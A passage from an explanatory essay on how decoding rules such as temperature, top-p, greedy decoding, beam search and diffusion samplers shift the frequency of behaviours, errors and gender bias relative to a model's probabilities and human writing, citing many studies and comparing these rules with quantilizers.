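| Squaring whole-output probabilities | 18% | 82% |
| Beam search with two partial texts | 0% | 100% |

The distribution that comes from sharpening whole outputs is called the power distribution. For an exponent α greater than 1, it gives a complete text x the probability

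p(x)^α / Σᵧ p(y)^α

where the sum runs over all possible texts y. Setting α to 1/T makes it comparable to sampling at temperature T. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call it a common misconception that the two are equivalent, and prove that they are not. They use the power distribution to improve reasoning without further training.

*Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a short proof of where the difference comes from. Temperature sampling and the power distribution both raise the probability of every token to the power α, but temperature sampling rescales at each step, while the power distribution rescales once, over all complete texts. In the example, the squared probabilities of the ten reasons after "Sorry" add up to 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, so temperature sampling multiplies each by ten to make them sum to one. This reverses the loss the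 honest option took from being split ten ways. The power distribution does not rescale at that step, so the loss remains.

*Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same difference as a single correction factor. The factor is the sum of p^α over all possible continuations of a token. Multiplying the weight that temperature sampling would use, p^α, by this factor and rescaling gives the power distribution's probability for that token. For α = 2, the factor is the chance that two independently sampled continuations would be identical. It is 0.1 after "Sorry" and 1 after "Traffic", so the weights of 0.36 and 0.16 become 0.036 and 0.16. At the last token there are no continuations, so the two methods give the same probabilities.

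Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, a different paper with the same main title, prove that for any α above 1 there are two-token texts for which temperature sampling and the power distribution barely overlap. In one case of their construction, 1 person in 11 chooses an opening with a single continuation, and the other 10 choose an opening with 10,000 equally likely continuations. With α = 2, temperature sampling reduces the rarer opening's probability from 9% to 1%, while the power distribution raises it to 99%.

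Whole-output sharpening therefore favours behaviour that people express in a fixed form, whether or not it is a mistake. It makes lying more common if liars share a stock excuse while honest people explain themselves in their own words. It can also reduce errors, because when a question has one correct answer and people get it wrong in many different ways, sharpening makes the correct answer more common.

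The sum over all texts is too large to compute except in toy examples, so practical methods only approximate the power distribution. Beam search is also approximate, and a small change in the number of partial texts it keeps can change its output completely. Suppose the first word has three options with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The first two each lead to ten equally likely endings, and the third leads to only one. The most probable complete text begins with the third option and has a probability of 0.25. A beam of two drops that option at the first step and never returns the text, while a beam of three always returns it. If that text is a mistake, widening the beam from two to three raises its frequency from 0% to 100%.

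### How much more common a bad event can become

The examples so far use known probabilities. A designer may instead want a guarantee that holds for any bad event, including ones nobody has thought of.

Suppose a decoding rule never gives a token more than c times the probability that the model gives it. By the product rule, it never gives a text of n tokens more than cⁿ times the model's probability. A bad event is a set of texts, so adding up their probabilities gives

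probability of the event under the rule ≤ cⁿ × its probability under the model

If the model imitates people perfectly, the probability on the right is also the human probability. For sampling at T = 1, c = 1, so it never makes a bad event more likely.

Top-p sampling with p = 0.9 keeps at least 90% of the probability at each step and divides the kept probabilities by their total, so c is at most 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Over 100 tokens, the bound allows an event's probability to rise by a factor of up to 1/0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 38,000. If the event's human probability is above about 1 in 38,000, the bound is greater than one and places no limit on how often the event occurs.

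In principle, top-p sampling can make some harms far more likely. Suppose it keeps exactly 90% of the probability at every step. Sampling at T = 1 would then produce a 100-token text with no excluded tokens only about once in 38,000 attempts, while top-p sampling would do so every time. A harm that requires 100 tokens with none excluded could therefore become 38,000 times as likely, though a harm that depends on an excluded token would disappear. In practice, the model is often nearly certain of the next token, so the factor is much smaller. If top-p sampling keeps 99% of the probability at each step, the factor over 100 tokens is only 2.7.

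Top-p sampling can also change the relative frequency of two texts it permits. If the rule keeps 90% of the probability at each of ten steps in one text, but all of it at every step in the other, the first text becomes 2.9 times as frequent relative to the second as it was in the model. *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (2024) compares this with global normalisation, which removes the same texts but rescales all the remaining ones by a single factor, so their relative frequencies stay as they were in the model.

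The paper also considers top-k sampling, which keeps only the k most likely tokens. In the worst case, where all tokens are equally likely, the kept tokens' share of the total probability is k divided by the vocabulary size. With k = 50 and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that share is 0.1%, so c could be as high as 1,000. A trained model rarely spreads probability so evenly, but the paper raises the question of whether top-p's advantage over top-k comes from its smaller distortion.

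For greedy decoding, as in the e-mail example, the factor at each step is 1 divided by the probability of the top token, and the factors multiply over a whole text. Low-temperature sampling has the same or a smaller factor at each step. For a 60 to 40 choice, the factor is 1.67 for greedy decoding and 1.15 for sampling at T = 0.5.

These factors matter most when a rare disaster requires several common slips to happen together. Suppose a program needs ten input checks, programmers leave out each check 60% of the time, independently of the others, and an attacker can get in only if all ten are missing. People leave out all ten 0.6% of the time. Sampling at T = 0.5 leaves them all out about 2.5% of the time, and greedy decoding does so every time, 165 times as often as people do.

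### Comparison with quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizers, which pick at random from the top fraction q of actions by reward, have the limit of 1/q given earlier. Top-p sampling is almost a quantilizer with q = p that ranks tokens by the model's own probability instead of by reward. In Carey's definition, a quantilizer gives the option on the borderline only part of its usual weight, so that exactly the fraction q remains. Top-p sampling instead keeps the whole token, so it usually retains slightly more than p of the probability.

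The more important difference is that a 0.1-quantilizer selects a complete answer, while top-p selects one token at a time. The quantilizer can raise an answer's probability by a factor of at most 10, however long the answer is. With top-p at 0.9, the worst-case factor passes 10 after 22 tokens and 100 after 44. A user can get the quantilizer's bound without computing the ranking exactly, by sampling 10 complete answers at T = 1 and keeping the one with the highest reward. An answer can be chosen only if it is among the 10, so its probability rises by a factor of at most 10.

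*When to use quantilization* explains that the guarantee depends on the largest ratio between the probability that a strategy gives an action and the probability that the base distribution gives it. Taylor also proved that, among all strategies that keep this ratio below a chosen limit, a quantilizer earns the most explicit reward. The decoding rules discussed here do not rank by an outside reward. They raise the worst-case ratio to produce more typical text, which is worthwhile only if typical text is better.

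A rule that always returns one answer does worst by this measure. Carey points out that when actions form a continuum, each has zero probability under the demonstrations, so a strategy that always picks one action has no guarantee against hidden losses. Long texts have nearly the same problem. If the top token has a probability of 0.5 at each of 100 steps, the greedy text has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, which gives a bound of about 10³⁰, too large to be useful.

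However, that figure would matter only if the harm depended on the exact wording, and most harms can result from many different texts. In the e-mail example, the greedy copy's limit for lying stays at about 1.4, no matter how improbable the particular sentence it writes. Estimating the risk of a decoding rule therefore requires the probability that a human would write any text that does the same damage.

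MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and the multiplication above suggests one reason. If a disaster depends on 100 successive answers, each chosen by a 0.1-quantilizer, the upper bound on the increase in its probability is a factor of 10¹⁰⁰, compared with 38,000 for 100 tokens of top-p sampling at 0.9.

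## Which setting would match human frequencies, and which settings are used

Sampling at T = 1 is the only common decoding rule that is guaranteed never to make a bad event more likely than it is under the model, so leaving the temperature at 1 seems an easy way to get the human error rate. If the model's probabilities equal the human frequencies, the sampling is calibrated, meaning that each behaviour appears as often as it does among the people the model imitates.

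Sampling at T = 1 is slightly too random for a base model, because the model gives a little too much probability to text that nobody would write. A post-trained model puts most of its probability on a few responses, so its output at T = 1 varies less than human writing does. Whether a deployed system matches human frequencies therefore depends on its weights as well as its settings.

### Why a base model's tail is too flat

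Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, trace the problem to the training penalty, which is infinite if a person writes a word to which the model gave zero probability. They argue that models hedge against this by giving a little probability to every word in the vocabulary. They treat the model's distribution as a mixture:

P(model) = λ × P(people) + (1 − λ) × Q

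Here Q is close to uniform over the vocabulary and λ is close to 1. Top-p and other truncation rules then remove Q by dropping unlikely tokens, which recovers the human distribution.

The e-mail example shows why truncation works better than a lower temperature for this kind of error. Suppose a base model has learned the 70 to 30 split between "almost" and "no", but spreads 5% of its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens that no employee would write.

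| Decoding rule | "almost" | "no" | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employees themselves | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Sampling at T = 1 | 66.5% | 28.5% | 5% |
| Top-p at 0.9 | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Sampling at T = 0.8 | 74.1% | 25.7% | 0.2% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Top-p restores the human frequencies exactly. Sampling at T = 0.8 removes nearly all of the stray tokens but also makes the lie more common than it is among the employees.

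A stray token can spoil all the text after it. Hewitt and colleagues show this with an older kind of model, which predicts each word by counting what followed the previous four words in its training data. The model's text is locally coherent without smoothing. When its predictions are smoothed by mixing in a uniform distribution, the text turns to nonsense as soon as a word is drawn from the uniform part, because the new four-word context doesn't appear in the training data and the model has no counts for it.

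Truncation can also remove things that people do write. At the start of a document, GPT-2 large (a 2019 model from OpenAI) gives "Trump" a probability of 96% after "Donald", so top-p at 0.95 removes every other continuation. It would also remove a mistake that people make 4% of the time if they choose the same correct option the other 96% of the time. If people made the mistake 6% of the time, top-p at 0.95 would keep it at 6%.

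To avoid this, Hewitt and colleagues propose η-sampling, which removes a word only if its probability is below both of two thresholds. One is a constant ε, for example 0.0009, and the other is √ε × e^(−H), where H is the entropy, which falls when many words are plausible. This rule would keep the 4% mistake. In their tests, people found long documents from η-sampling more plausible than those from top-p.

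The mixture is an acknowledged idealisation that puts all of the model's error in the tail. If a model has learned a 60 to 40 split where people divide 70 to 30, removing the tail leaves the split at 60 to 40.

### Does truncation bring text closer to human writing?

*MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) introduced a measure that is now commonly used to test how closely machine text matches human text. It uses a language model to turn each text into a vector, clusters the human and machine texts together, and compares how the two groups are spread across the clusters. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a higher score means a closer match.

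For GPT-2 xl, the largest GPT-2 model, *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) reports MAUVE scores of 0.016 for greedy decoding, 0.882 for plain sampling at T = 1 and 0.940 for top-p sampling. Truncation helps, but its gain over plain sampling is much smaller than the gap between either kind of sampling and greedy decoding. In the 2021 results, however, plain sampling scored better than top-p for Grover large, one version of a news-writing model.

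MAUVE compares whole collections of texts, so it reveals little about how often any particular mistake occurs. If a decoding rule doubled the rate of one kind of lie without moving texts between clusters, the score would stay the same. A rule can also score higher by removing gibberish, even if it makes some minority opinion rarer. The results support mild truncation as a way to get text that looks human, which is a weaker property than matching human frequencies.

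*Impact of Decoding Methods on Human Alignment of Conversational LLMs* (Furniturewala, Jaidka and Sharma, 2024) compared generated conversations with human ones in substance, style and psychological traits. Lower values of p and fewer beams gave a closer match. The results differed between task-oriented and open-ended conversations, so a p that suits one kind may not suit the other.

### Long outputs drift away from human text

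The flat tail matters more as an output grows, because every stray token stays in the context. Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, measured the effect with perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing among. GPT-2's perplexity on human text was 23.7, and the corresponding figure rose to 61.2 in its own long generations. The figure also rose for three other models, with the smallest increase from 28.1 to 34.7.

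They also prove that a small error on each token gives little control over long outputs. Suppose the human distribution diverges from the model by ε nats per token, over n tokens. The probability of any event, such as the text containing a certain mistake, can then differ between people and model by up to

√(2εn)

With ε = 0.001, this limits the difference to 10 percentage points for a five-token reply. For a 2,000-token text, the bound is 2, which has no effect because probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. A model could therefore match people closely on short replies and still have a very different error rate over a long report, even at T = 1.

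GPT-2 is old and small, so larger models might not have the problem. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, tested this on base models with 0.4 to 72 billion parameters. For each of 5,000 examples, they gave the model the first 128 tokens of a Wikipedia passage, a short story or a solution to a programming problem, and let it continue for up to 1,024 tokens. They compared the entropy of the model's continuations with its average penalty (log-loss) on the real ones. The two are equal for a perfect model.

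The log-loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly as the text went on, while the entropy of the generated text kept rising. This rise was about as fast for large models as for small ones on Wikipedia and stories, but smaller for larger models on code.

Cao and colleagues' explanation starts from words or ideas that a model has seen only once. The model has to give them some probability, but when it produces one, it predicts poorly what should follow. More training data provides further examples of these words and ideas, but also introduces new rare ones. How fast the drift shrinks as data grows depends on how quickly frequencies fall with rank. If they fall as they do in ordinary prose, Cao and colleagues predict that the drift shrinks with roughly the tenth root of the amount of data, so cutting it tenfold would take ten billion times as much data. For code, the predicted exponent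 is about a third, so the same reduction would take about a thousand times as much. The measured trends roughly matched these predictions, but three datasets are too few to establish the relationship.

Lowering the temperature to between 0.8 and 0.95 reduces the excess entropy, and the temperature that removes it is similar for models of different sizes. But every such reduction also raises the log-loss, which means the sharpened probabilities fit human text worse. In the table above, for example, T = 0.8 removes the stray tokens but distorts the split between real answers. A temperature that matches the total randomness of human text therefore doesn't necessarily match how often people do each thing.

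In these tests, T = 1 fitted human text better than any lower temperature. It is the best available setting for a base model continuing human-written text by a few words. For long texts, no ordinary temperature matches human frequencies, because errors build up at T = 1 and lower temperatures favour the most common choices.

A better correction exists in theory. Braverman and colleagues prove that the power distribution, with its exponent fitted to human text, makes the entropy match the log-loss without worsening the fit to human text, but nobody can compute that distribution exactly for real texts. Cao and colleagues prove that a step-by-step version, which penalises tokens that lead to high-entropy continuations, would also work, but it needs a separate predictor for every step and every candidate token, and they describe it as impractical.

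### Post-training sharpens the weights themselves

Most people use post-trained models, which err in the opposite direction. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, lowers entropy and raises log-loss, much as lowering the temperature does. The largest tuned models had too little entropy even at T = 1.

In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025) measured how this affects opinions. They took 742 books with ten human reviews each from the review site Goodreads, and had several models write up to ten reviews of each book. A classifier labelled each review positive or negative. With ten labels, an average above 0.95 means all ten reviews were positive.

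| Reviewer | Books with an average above 0.95 | Implied share of positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| People on Goodreads | 2.8% | 70% |
| Llama-2, base model | 5.9% | 75% |
| Vicuna, tuned on example conversations | 44.7% | 92% |
| Llama-2-chat, tuned on human preferences | 82.1% | 98% |

The last column is a rough calculation that is not in the paper. It assumes that every book has the same chance of a positive review, so the true averages are somewhat lower, but it shows the scale of the change. To turn a 70 to 30 split into 98 to 2 by decoding alone, an operator would need a temperature of about 0.2. Yet Wu and colleagues obtained the figure for Llama-2-chat at T = 1.2 with no top-p cut-off, which is more random than sampling from the model's own probabilities.

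All three models in the table share the same base, so the comparison suggests that post-training is the main cause. The size of the gap is less certain because the researchers had to guess that the Goodreads reviews were in the training data. They also discarded generated reviews with high perplexity, which may have removed some unusual opinions along with the gibberish.

Raising the temperature further did not solve the problem. At T = 1.5 without top-p, only 51% of Llama-2-chat's reviews passed the coherence check, compared with 99.8% at T = 1. Asking the model to write as a particular person helped more, lowering the share of books with only positive reviews from 82% to 58%. For GPT-4, a similar request lowered it only from 100% to 97.6%.

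Temperature cannot undo this kind of sharpening because it applies to every token in the text. In a long review, a few words may determine whether the opinion is positive or negative, while hundreds of other tokens only need to be correct. A temperature high enough to bring back negative reviews therefore also brings back misspellings and random words.

One-word answers avoid that difficulty but still show the bias. In *B-score*, Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for a random digit in 1,000 separate conversations at each of three temperatures. It answered 7 every time at T = 0, about 70% of the time at T = 0.7 and about 40% at T = 1.5. The temperature formula implies that it would answer 7 about half the time at T = 1, which they did not test. Raising the temperature shrinks the lead of the most likely option but never removes it, so no finite temperature could bring 7 down to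 an equal share.

The digit test is limited evidence about human frequencies because Vo and colleagues compare the answers with a uniform 10%. People who try to name a random digit also tend to favour 7, so a calibrated imitator would too. Without a human sample or access to GPT-4o's base model, nobody can tell how much of the model's preference comes from imitating people and how much from post-training. The result does show that an operator can move the frequency of a habit between 40% and 100% by changing only the temperature.

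Vo and colleagues also repeated the question within one conversation, so that the model could see its earlier answers. The model then chose each digit nearly equally often. This helps someone who wants variety within one conversation, but thousands of users who each ask once will still mostly get 7.

### The settings that developers use

Translation and speech recognition systems have long relied on search, which has tended to improve their scores. The 2017 translation system that introduced the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, used beam search with a width of four. Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, used a width of five and switched to sampling at rising temperatures only when the transcript looked faulty. These systems learn from human translations and transcripts, so they are imitation models, but they do not sample by default.

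Companies that offer chat models through an API have mostly set T = 1 as the default. OpenAI and Anthropic did so in 2024 and 2025, and let developers choose lower values for many models. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers, with the temperature fixed at 1. In November 2025, Google advised developers to keep Gemini 3 at its default of 1 because lower values could cause loops.

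Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have more often recommended some sharpening. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024 with defaults of T = 0.6 and top-p = 0.9. DeepSeek recommended T = 0.6 for its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. In April 2025, Alibaba recommended T = 0.6 and top-p = 0.95 for Qwen3's reasoning mode and warned users against greedy decoding.

Default settings also depend on where a model runs. Vo and colleagues, who tested models from 2024, list defaults of 0.3 for Cohere's Command R models, 0.6 for Llama 3.1 on the SambaNova cloud service, 0.7 for GPT-4o and 1.0 for Gemini 1.5. OpenAI's own API default for GPT-4o is 1. Developers who build products on these models can choose other values and seldom publish them, so defaults are only a rough guide to the settings behind the text people read.

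The claim that deployed imitators rarely sample at T = 1 is correct for translation, speech recognition, and open-weight models whose users follow the recommended settings. It is not true in general of hosted chat models, which may well run at T = 1, although post-training has already moved their probabilities away from the human ones.

### What an operator would gain by sampling at T = 1

An operator worried about amplified errors could sample at T = 1 and accept some loss of quality. Grover found such a loss in OLMoE-7B, the only base model of the three tested. On 240 problems in arithmetic and variable tracking, it answered 14 (5.8%) correctly under greedy decoding and about nine (3.8%) at T = 1. With so few correct answers, the size of the effect is uncertain, but its direction fits the account of stray tokens.

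Sampling from a base model at T = 1 gives something close to human frequencies over short outputs. The Llama-2 reviews suggest that the match can be fairly good even for a whole review, at least on a broad trait such as whether the reviewer liked the book. For longer texts, a light truncation that removes only very improbable tokens is probably better than T = 1 alone. It prevents some of the drift and leaves the odds between common options unchanged at each step. But it also removes the rarest human behaviours, including any rare mistakes, so an operator who wants to study those would have to sample without truncation and accept the stray tokens.

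For a post-trained model, sampling at T = 1 reduces accuracy less but also restores less of the human frequencies. In Grover's test, the two instruction-tuned models each scored about the same at every temperature, with Qwen2.5-3B at about 12% correct and Mixtral-8x7B at about 30%. One likely reason is that they put so much probability on their first choice that sampling seldom picks anything else. Moving such a model from greedy decoding to T = 1 removes the sharpening that the decoding rule adds. This can change the output a great deal where the model still spreads its probability over several options, as GPT-4o does with its digits. It cannot bring back the human split between good and bad reviews, because the weights no longer contain that split in a form that temperature can recover.

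The original claim about error rates holds only if the model's probabilities match human ones and the decoding rule preserves them. Among widely used systems, translation and speech models come closest to meeting the first condition, but their operators use search instead of sampling. Chat models more often sample at T = 1, but their training has deliberately made them unlike the average writer. A base model that writes short texts at T = 1 comes closest to meeting both conditions, but few members of the public use one.

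## Measured effects on majority and minority behaviour

Researchers measure how much of a system's departure from human frequencies comes from its decoding rule by running the same trained model under several rules and counting how often some behaviour appears. Many of these experiments count gendered words, which are easy to find in text and which people use unevenly.

### Pronouns in machine translation

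*Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation* (Roberts, Liang and colleagues, 2020) compared sampling with search in models that translate between English and German. One fault it measured was copying, where more than half the words of a translation also appear in the original sentence. Sampling at T = 1 copied at nearly the same rate as the training data, and beam search copied more often. Copying is rare in human translations, so search amplified a minority behaviour. This is probably because search favours behaviour with a fixed form, and a copied sentence has only one form while a real translation can take many.

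They also compared how beam search and sampling handle gender. Beam search produces better translations, so they matched the two systems on BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many words and phrases it shares with a human one. The fully trained model scored 16.2 with sampling and about 14 points more with beam search. To bring the beam search score down to 16.2, they trained a second model on a single pass through a third of the training data.

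| Human translation contains | Sampling, fully trained model | Beam search, briefly trained model |
|---|---|---|
| "she" | 35% also have it | 4% also have it |
| "her" | 33% also have it | 2% also have it |

Beam search did better than sampling on male pronouns, which it never replaced with female ones. But it replaced female pronouns with male ones more often than sampling did.

These two systems differ in training as well as decoding, so decoding may not explain the whole gap. A model trained on little data may not have learned when the German "sie" means "she", in which case it would favour male pronouns under any decoding rule.

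The fully trained models give cleaner evidence because only the decoding rule changed. In translations into English, where the training data contain more male pronouns, beam search raised the share of male pronouns. In translations into German, it raised the share of the female pronoun "sie" ("she"), which is more common than "er" ("he") because it can also mean "they" or "you". In both cases, beam search raised the share of the more frequent pronoun, as the log-odds rule would predict.

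A simple classifier based on word counts also could not distinguish samples at T = 1 from human translations, but it identified beam-search output more than 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Switching from beam search to sampling would still cut the BLEU score by about half.

In many sentences only one gender is correct, so a translation model should not aim to match human frequencies. *First the Worst* (Saunders, Sallis and Byrne, 2021) used the WinoMT test, whose English sentences contain a pronoun that reveals the gender of a person identified by profession. The translation must give the profession the matching grammatical gender.

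| How the system picks a translation | German | Spanish | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable, beam of 4 | 60.1% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
| Most probable, beam of 20 | 59.0% | 46.4% | 46.8% |
| Best gender match among the 20 | 74.3% | 63.5% | 59.3% |

Searching more widely for a probable translation made gender accuracy slightly worse. The twenty candidates often included a correct translation, but it ranked below a more probable one with the wrong gender. The last row uses the test's own labels for who the pronoun refers to. When a second model had to identify that person instead, accuracy was only one to three points lower. A large share of the errors therefore came from choosing by probability, since the translation model had already produced a correct translation.

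### Diffusion models and the tokens they keep

Che, Haque and colleagues (2026) studied diffusion language models in *Who Gets Unmasked?*. These models start with a row of blank positions and fill them over several steps, rather than writing from left to right. At each step the sampler draws a token for every blank, keeps some of the draws, and leaves the other positions blank for the next step.

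LLaDA, an openly available diffusion model, keeps the draws with the highest probabilities by default. Che and colleagues call this rule "peeking" because whether a token is kept depends on which token was drawn.

Suppose a model gives "he" a 60% chance and "she" a 40% chance of filling a blank, and the temperature is 1. If the sampler keeps half of the "he" draws at each step but only a quarter of the "she" draws, then 30% of attempts end in "he", 10% end in "she", and the rest are redrawn. After enough steps, "he" fills the blank 75% of the time, even though every draw follows the model's probabilities, because the sampler rejects a larger share of the "she" draws.

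Che and colleagues prove that peeking never lowers the odds of the more probable option, at any temperature, if the rest of the text does not affect the choice. They estimate it multiplies those odds by about 2.3 in LLaDA, which would cut a less probable option's chance from 40% to 22%. In Dream, another diffusion model, peeking is optional, and the estimated factor is about 50, with a wide margin of error.

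### Comparing stories with the model's own probabilities

To measure the sampler's effect, Che and colleagues first estimated what the model would write without it. They ran the model once on a fully blank page and recorded the probability that the first gendered pronoun would be female, which they call the model's belief. As a check, they generated 120 stories for each of 60 occupations at T = 1, filling one position at a time in an order that did not depend on the model's predictions. In theory, this samples exactly from the model. The belief closely matched the share of female pronouns in the stories, with a rank correlation of 0.97 for LLaDA and 0.95 for Dream.

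They then had each sampler write stories about people in the 60 occupations and fitted a line relating the log-odds of a female protagonist in the stories to the log-odds in the belief. A slope of 1 means the stories follow the belief, and a higher slope means they exaggerate it. With a slope of 1.80 and no other effect, a belief of 70% would correspond to a female protagonist in 82% of stories.

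| Sampler (T = 0.5 and top-p = 0.9, except greedy) | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 2.17 | 3.48 |
| Peeking | 1.80 | 2.97 |
| Most confident positions first, without peeking | 1.53 | 2.33 |
| Random order | 1.49 | 2.16 |

Peeking adds about 0.28 to LLaDA's slope of 1.80 (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.51), based on a comparison of the second and third rows. Even without peeking, the log-odds rule at T = 0.5 would give a slope of 2 for a single choice between two words.

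The effect of peeking is clearer at higher temperatures. Che and colleagues repeated the LLaDA test without top-p:

| Temperature | Slope with peeking | Slope without peeking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.00 | 1.81 |
| 0.5 | 1.80 | 1.44 |
| 0.7 | 1.78 | 1.16 |
| 1.0 | 1.73 | 0.76 |
| 1.3 | 1.43 | 0.57 |

A higher temperature makes the sampler draw unlikely tokens more often, but peeking keeps rejecting them. At T = 1.3, the sampler chose a token other than the most probable one 90% of the time without peeking and 38% of the time with it. Setting T = 1 therefore does not produce calibrated sampling under LLaDA's default rule.

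Removing peeking is also not enough. The slope of 0.76 at T = 1 is too low because the sampler filled two positions at once, without letting either choice affect the other. Filling one position per step gave an almost exactly faithful slope of 1.01, but the text was poor. At least three quarters of LLaDA's stories at that temperature contained stray Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters.

### The missing managers

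LLaDA assigned a 66% probability to a manager in a story being a woman, but its default sampler wrote a female manager in only 21% of stories. Amplifying the majority cannot explain this drop, because women were the majority and a slope of 1.80 would have raised their share to about 77%.

Che and colleagues trace such reversals to the order in which the sampler fills positions in the text. By default, LLaDA starts with the positions where its predictions are most confident, and the words it writes there tend to suggest a man before any pronoun appears. For occupations where the belief was between 40% and 60% female, this default produced about 14 percentage points fewer women than an even split. Filling positions in random order did not produce this shift in LLaDA.

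In a test of this explanation, stories were stopped just before the first gendered word and then all finished in random order. In these balanced occupations, 69% of protagonists were male when the sampler had started with the positions where the model was most confident, and 49% when it had started in random order. The early words therefore caused much of the shift. The male share also rose from 55% to 80% when the default sampler filled four positions per step instead of one.

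The manager is an extreme case even so. Putting the average shift towards men together with the slope gives a female share of about 60% for a belief of 66%. (The paper does not do this calculation, which uses its fitted line.)

### Choosing the pronoun first

Che and colleagues propose a remedy called Fork-First Sampling, which takes the model's probability for each gender before any text is written, draws the protagonist's gender from those probabilities, and places the matching pronoun in the position most likely to hold the subject. The ordinary sampler then fills in the rest, at any temperature.

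The slope fell to 1.04 for LLaDA and 1.05 for Dream. The method requires one extra run of the model per story. At least 98% of stories kept the chosen gender, and the stories were more fluent than those from the default sampler. The method can also be set to a chosen ratio instead of the belief, and it came within 1.4 percentage points of an even split.

An operator can therefore sample one important choice from the model's own probabilities, to preserve human frequencies, and use a low temperature for the rest of the output, to keep the text fluent. Someone has to identify the choice in advance, so the method would not restore the human rate of a mistake that nobody had thought to look for. As tested, it also works only for choices that a single token determines.

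Che and colleagues found the same problem with opinions when they asked LLaDA and Dream 250 survey questions, 20 times each. They counted a question as collapsed if one answer made up at least 90% of the responses even though the model had given no answer a probability above 70%. At T = 1, peeking collapsed 14% of questions for LLaDA and 16% for Dream, compared with 2% to 3% without it. At T = 0.5 with top-p at 0.9, 29% and 35% collapsed even without peeking, so the lower temperature suppressed minority opinions more than peeking did.

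### When the decoding rule changes little

Che and colleagues also gave the story prompts to Qwen2.5-7B, a post-trained model that writes from left to right. The share of female protagonists was 78.6% at T = 1, 79.3% at T = 0.7, 80.5% at T = 0.5 with top-p at 0.9, and 81.7% under greedy decoding. If the share at T = 1 had been 78.6% for every occupation, and the model had chosen the pronoun in a single step, greedy decoding would have raised the share to 100%.

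The change could be small because Qwen, like many post-trained models, assigned nearly all the probability to one answer for each prompt. Greedy decoding cannot make an answer much more frequent when the model already gives it 99% of the time.

It could also mean that large changes cancelled out. Suppose women appeared in 90% of stories for eight of ten occupations and in 35% for the other two. The average would be 79%, and greedy decoding would move it only to 80%, even though it would remove all women from two occupations and all men from the other eight. The published averages for Qwen don't show which explanation is right, but they are evidence that an overall rate can stay nearly constant across decoding rules in a widely used kind of model.

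Decoding also has little effect on an error that the model makes almost every time. In another test, Che and colleagues gave the models texts about people who had stated their pronouns. For people who use "xe", LLaDA's probabilities favoured other pronouns 96% of the time, and its output used them 95% of the time. Changing the sampler did not fix this. For more common pronouns, the stated one was usually the most probable, so peeking did not make this mistake more frequent.

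### Why bias scores give mixed results

Studies of social bias often score how negative a model's sentences are about different groups. Negative sentences are usually in the minority, so sharpening tends to make them rarer, though not by the same amount for every group.

*An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness* (Dhamala, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gave GPT-2 openings such as "The woman worked as" and used a classifier to count completions that showed low regard for the person. Lowering the temperature within the range from 0.9 to 0.4 reduced the share of these completions from 28.1% to 15.6% for women and from 32.9% to 26.6% for men. This was a relative drop of 44% for women but only 19% for men, so the gap between them grew from 4.8 to 11 percentage points. Whether the lower temperature helped depends on whether one cares more about reducing low-regard completions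 or about equal treatment.

Changing top-p can also reverse which group a model writes about more favourably. In the same study, GPT-2 switched between favouring Christians and favouring Muslims at a top-p of about 0.65.

Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, divided the average toxicity of sentences about women by that of sentences about men. For GPT-3 on one set of prompts, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.6 raised this ratio from 1.31 to 1.88. With a second toxicity classifier, the ratio rose only from 1.29 to 1.36.

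Ratios like this can grow even as a behaviour becomes rarer. If a model insults one group 10% of the time and another 20% of the time, and each time makes a single choice between insulting and not insulting, sampling at T = 0.5 reduces the rates to about 1.2% and 5.9%. The ratio rises from 2 to almost 5, while the number of insults falls by more than two thirds.

The choice of toxicity classifier can affect the result more than the temperature does. For 30-token completions of openings taken from Wikipedia, Akyürek and colleagues found that the ratio of toxicity between genders was about 1.6 with one classifier and 0.83 with the other, with almost no difference between the two temperatures. Which gender received the more toxic text therefore depended on the classifier. GPT-3 wrote only five completions per opening, so small changes in these ratios could be chance.

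Newer studies also disagree about whether a higher temperature increases or reduces bias. *Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested stereotypes from Nepal, found that average agreement with biased statements rose from 0.36 to 0.43 as the temperature rose from 0 to 1. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026), a higher temperature weakened the link between GPT-OSS-20B's pronouns and cultural stereotypes, at least when no earlier pronoun had primed the model. *DIF* (2025) found mostly noise across temperatures, and *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that no single temperature minimised bias in all four models.

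Sharpening can produce all of these results. A bias score averages over many contexts, so, as with the missing input checks, it can rise or fall depending on how often the stereotyped answer is already the most likely one. To test the claim about amplification, a study has to report the model's probabilities in each context, as Che and colleagues did, but most studies of bias report only the overall score.

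The choice of sampler can change which diffusion model looks least biased. *Beyond Model Weights* (Saito, Oba and colleagues, 2026) tested LLaDA, a newer version of LLaDA, and Dream with 24 combinations of sampling settings. Each model's bias score varied by more than 40% across the settings, and the models' ranking often changed. Training the models to be less biased lowered their average scores, but the scores still depended heavily on the settings. Some of Dream's results are unreliable because it often failed to answer in the required format at the fastest settings.

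### Models that learn from their own output

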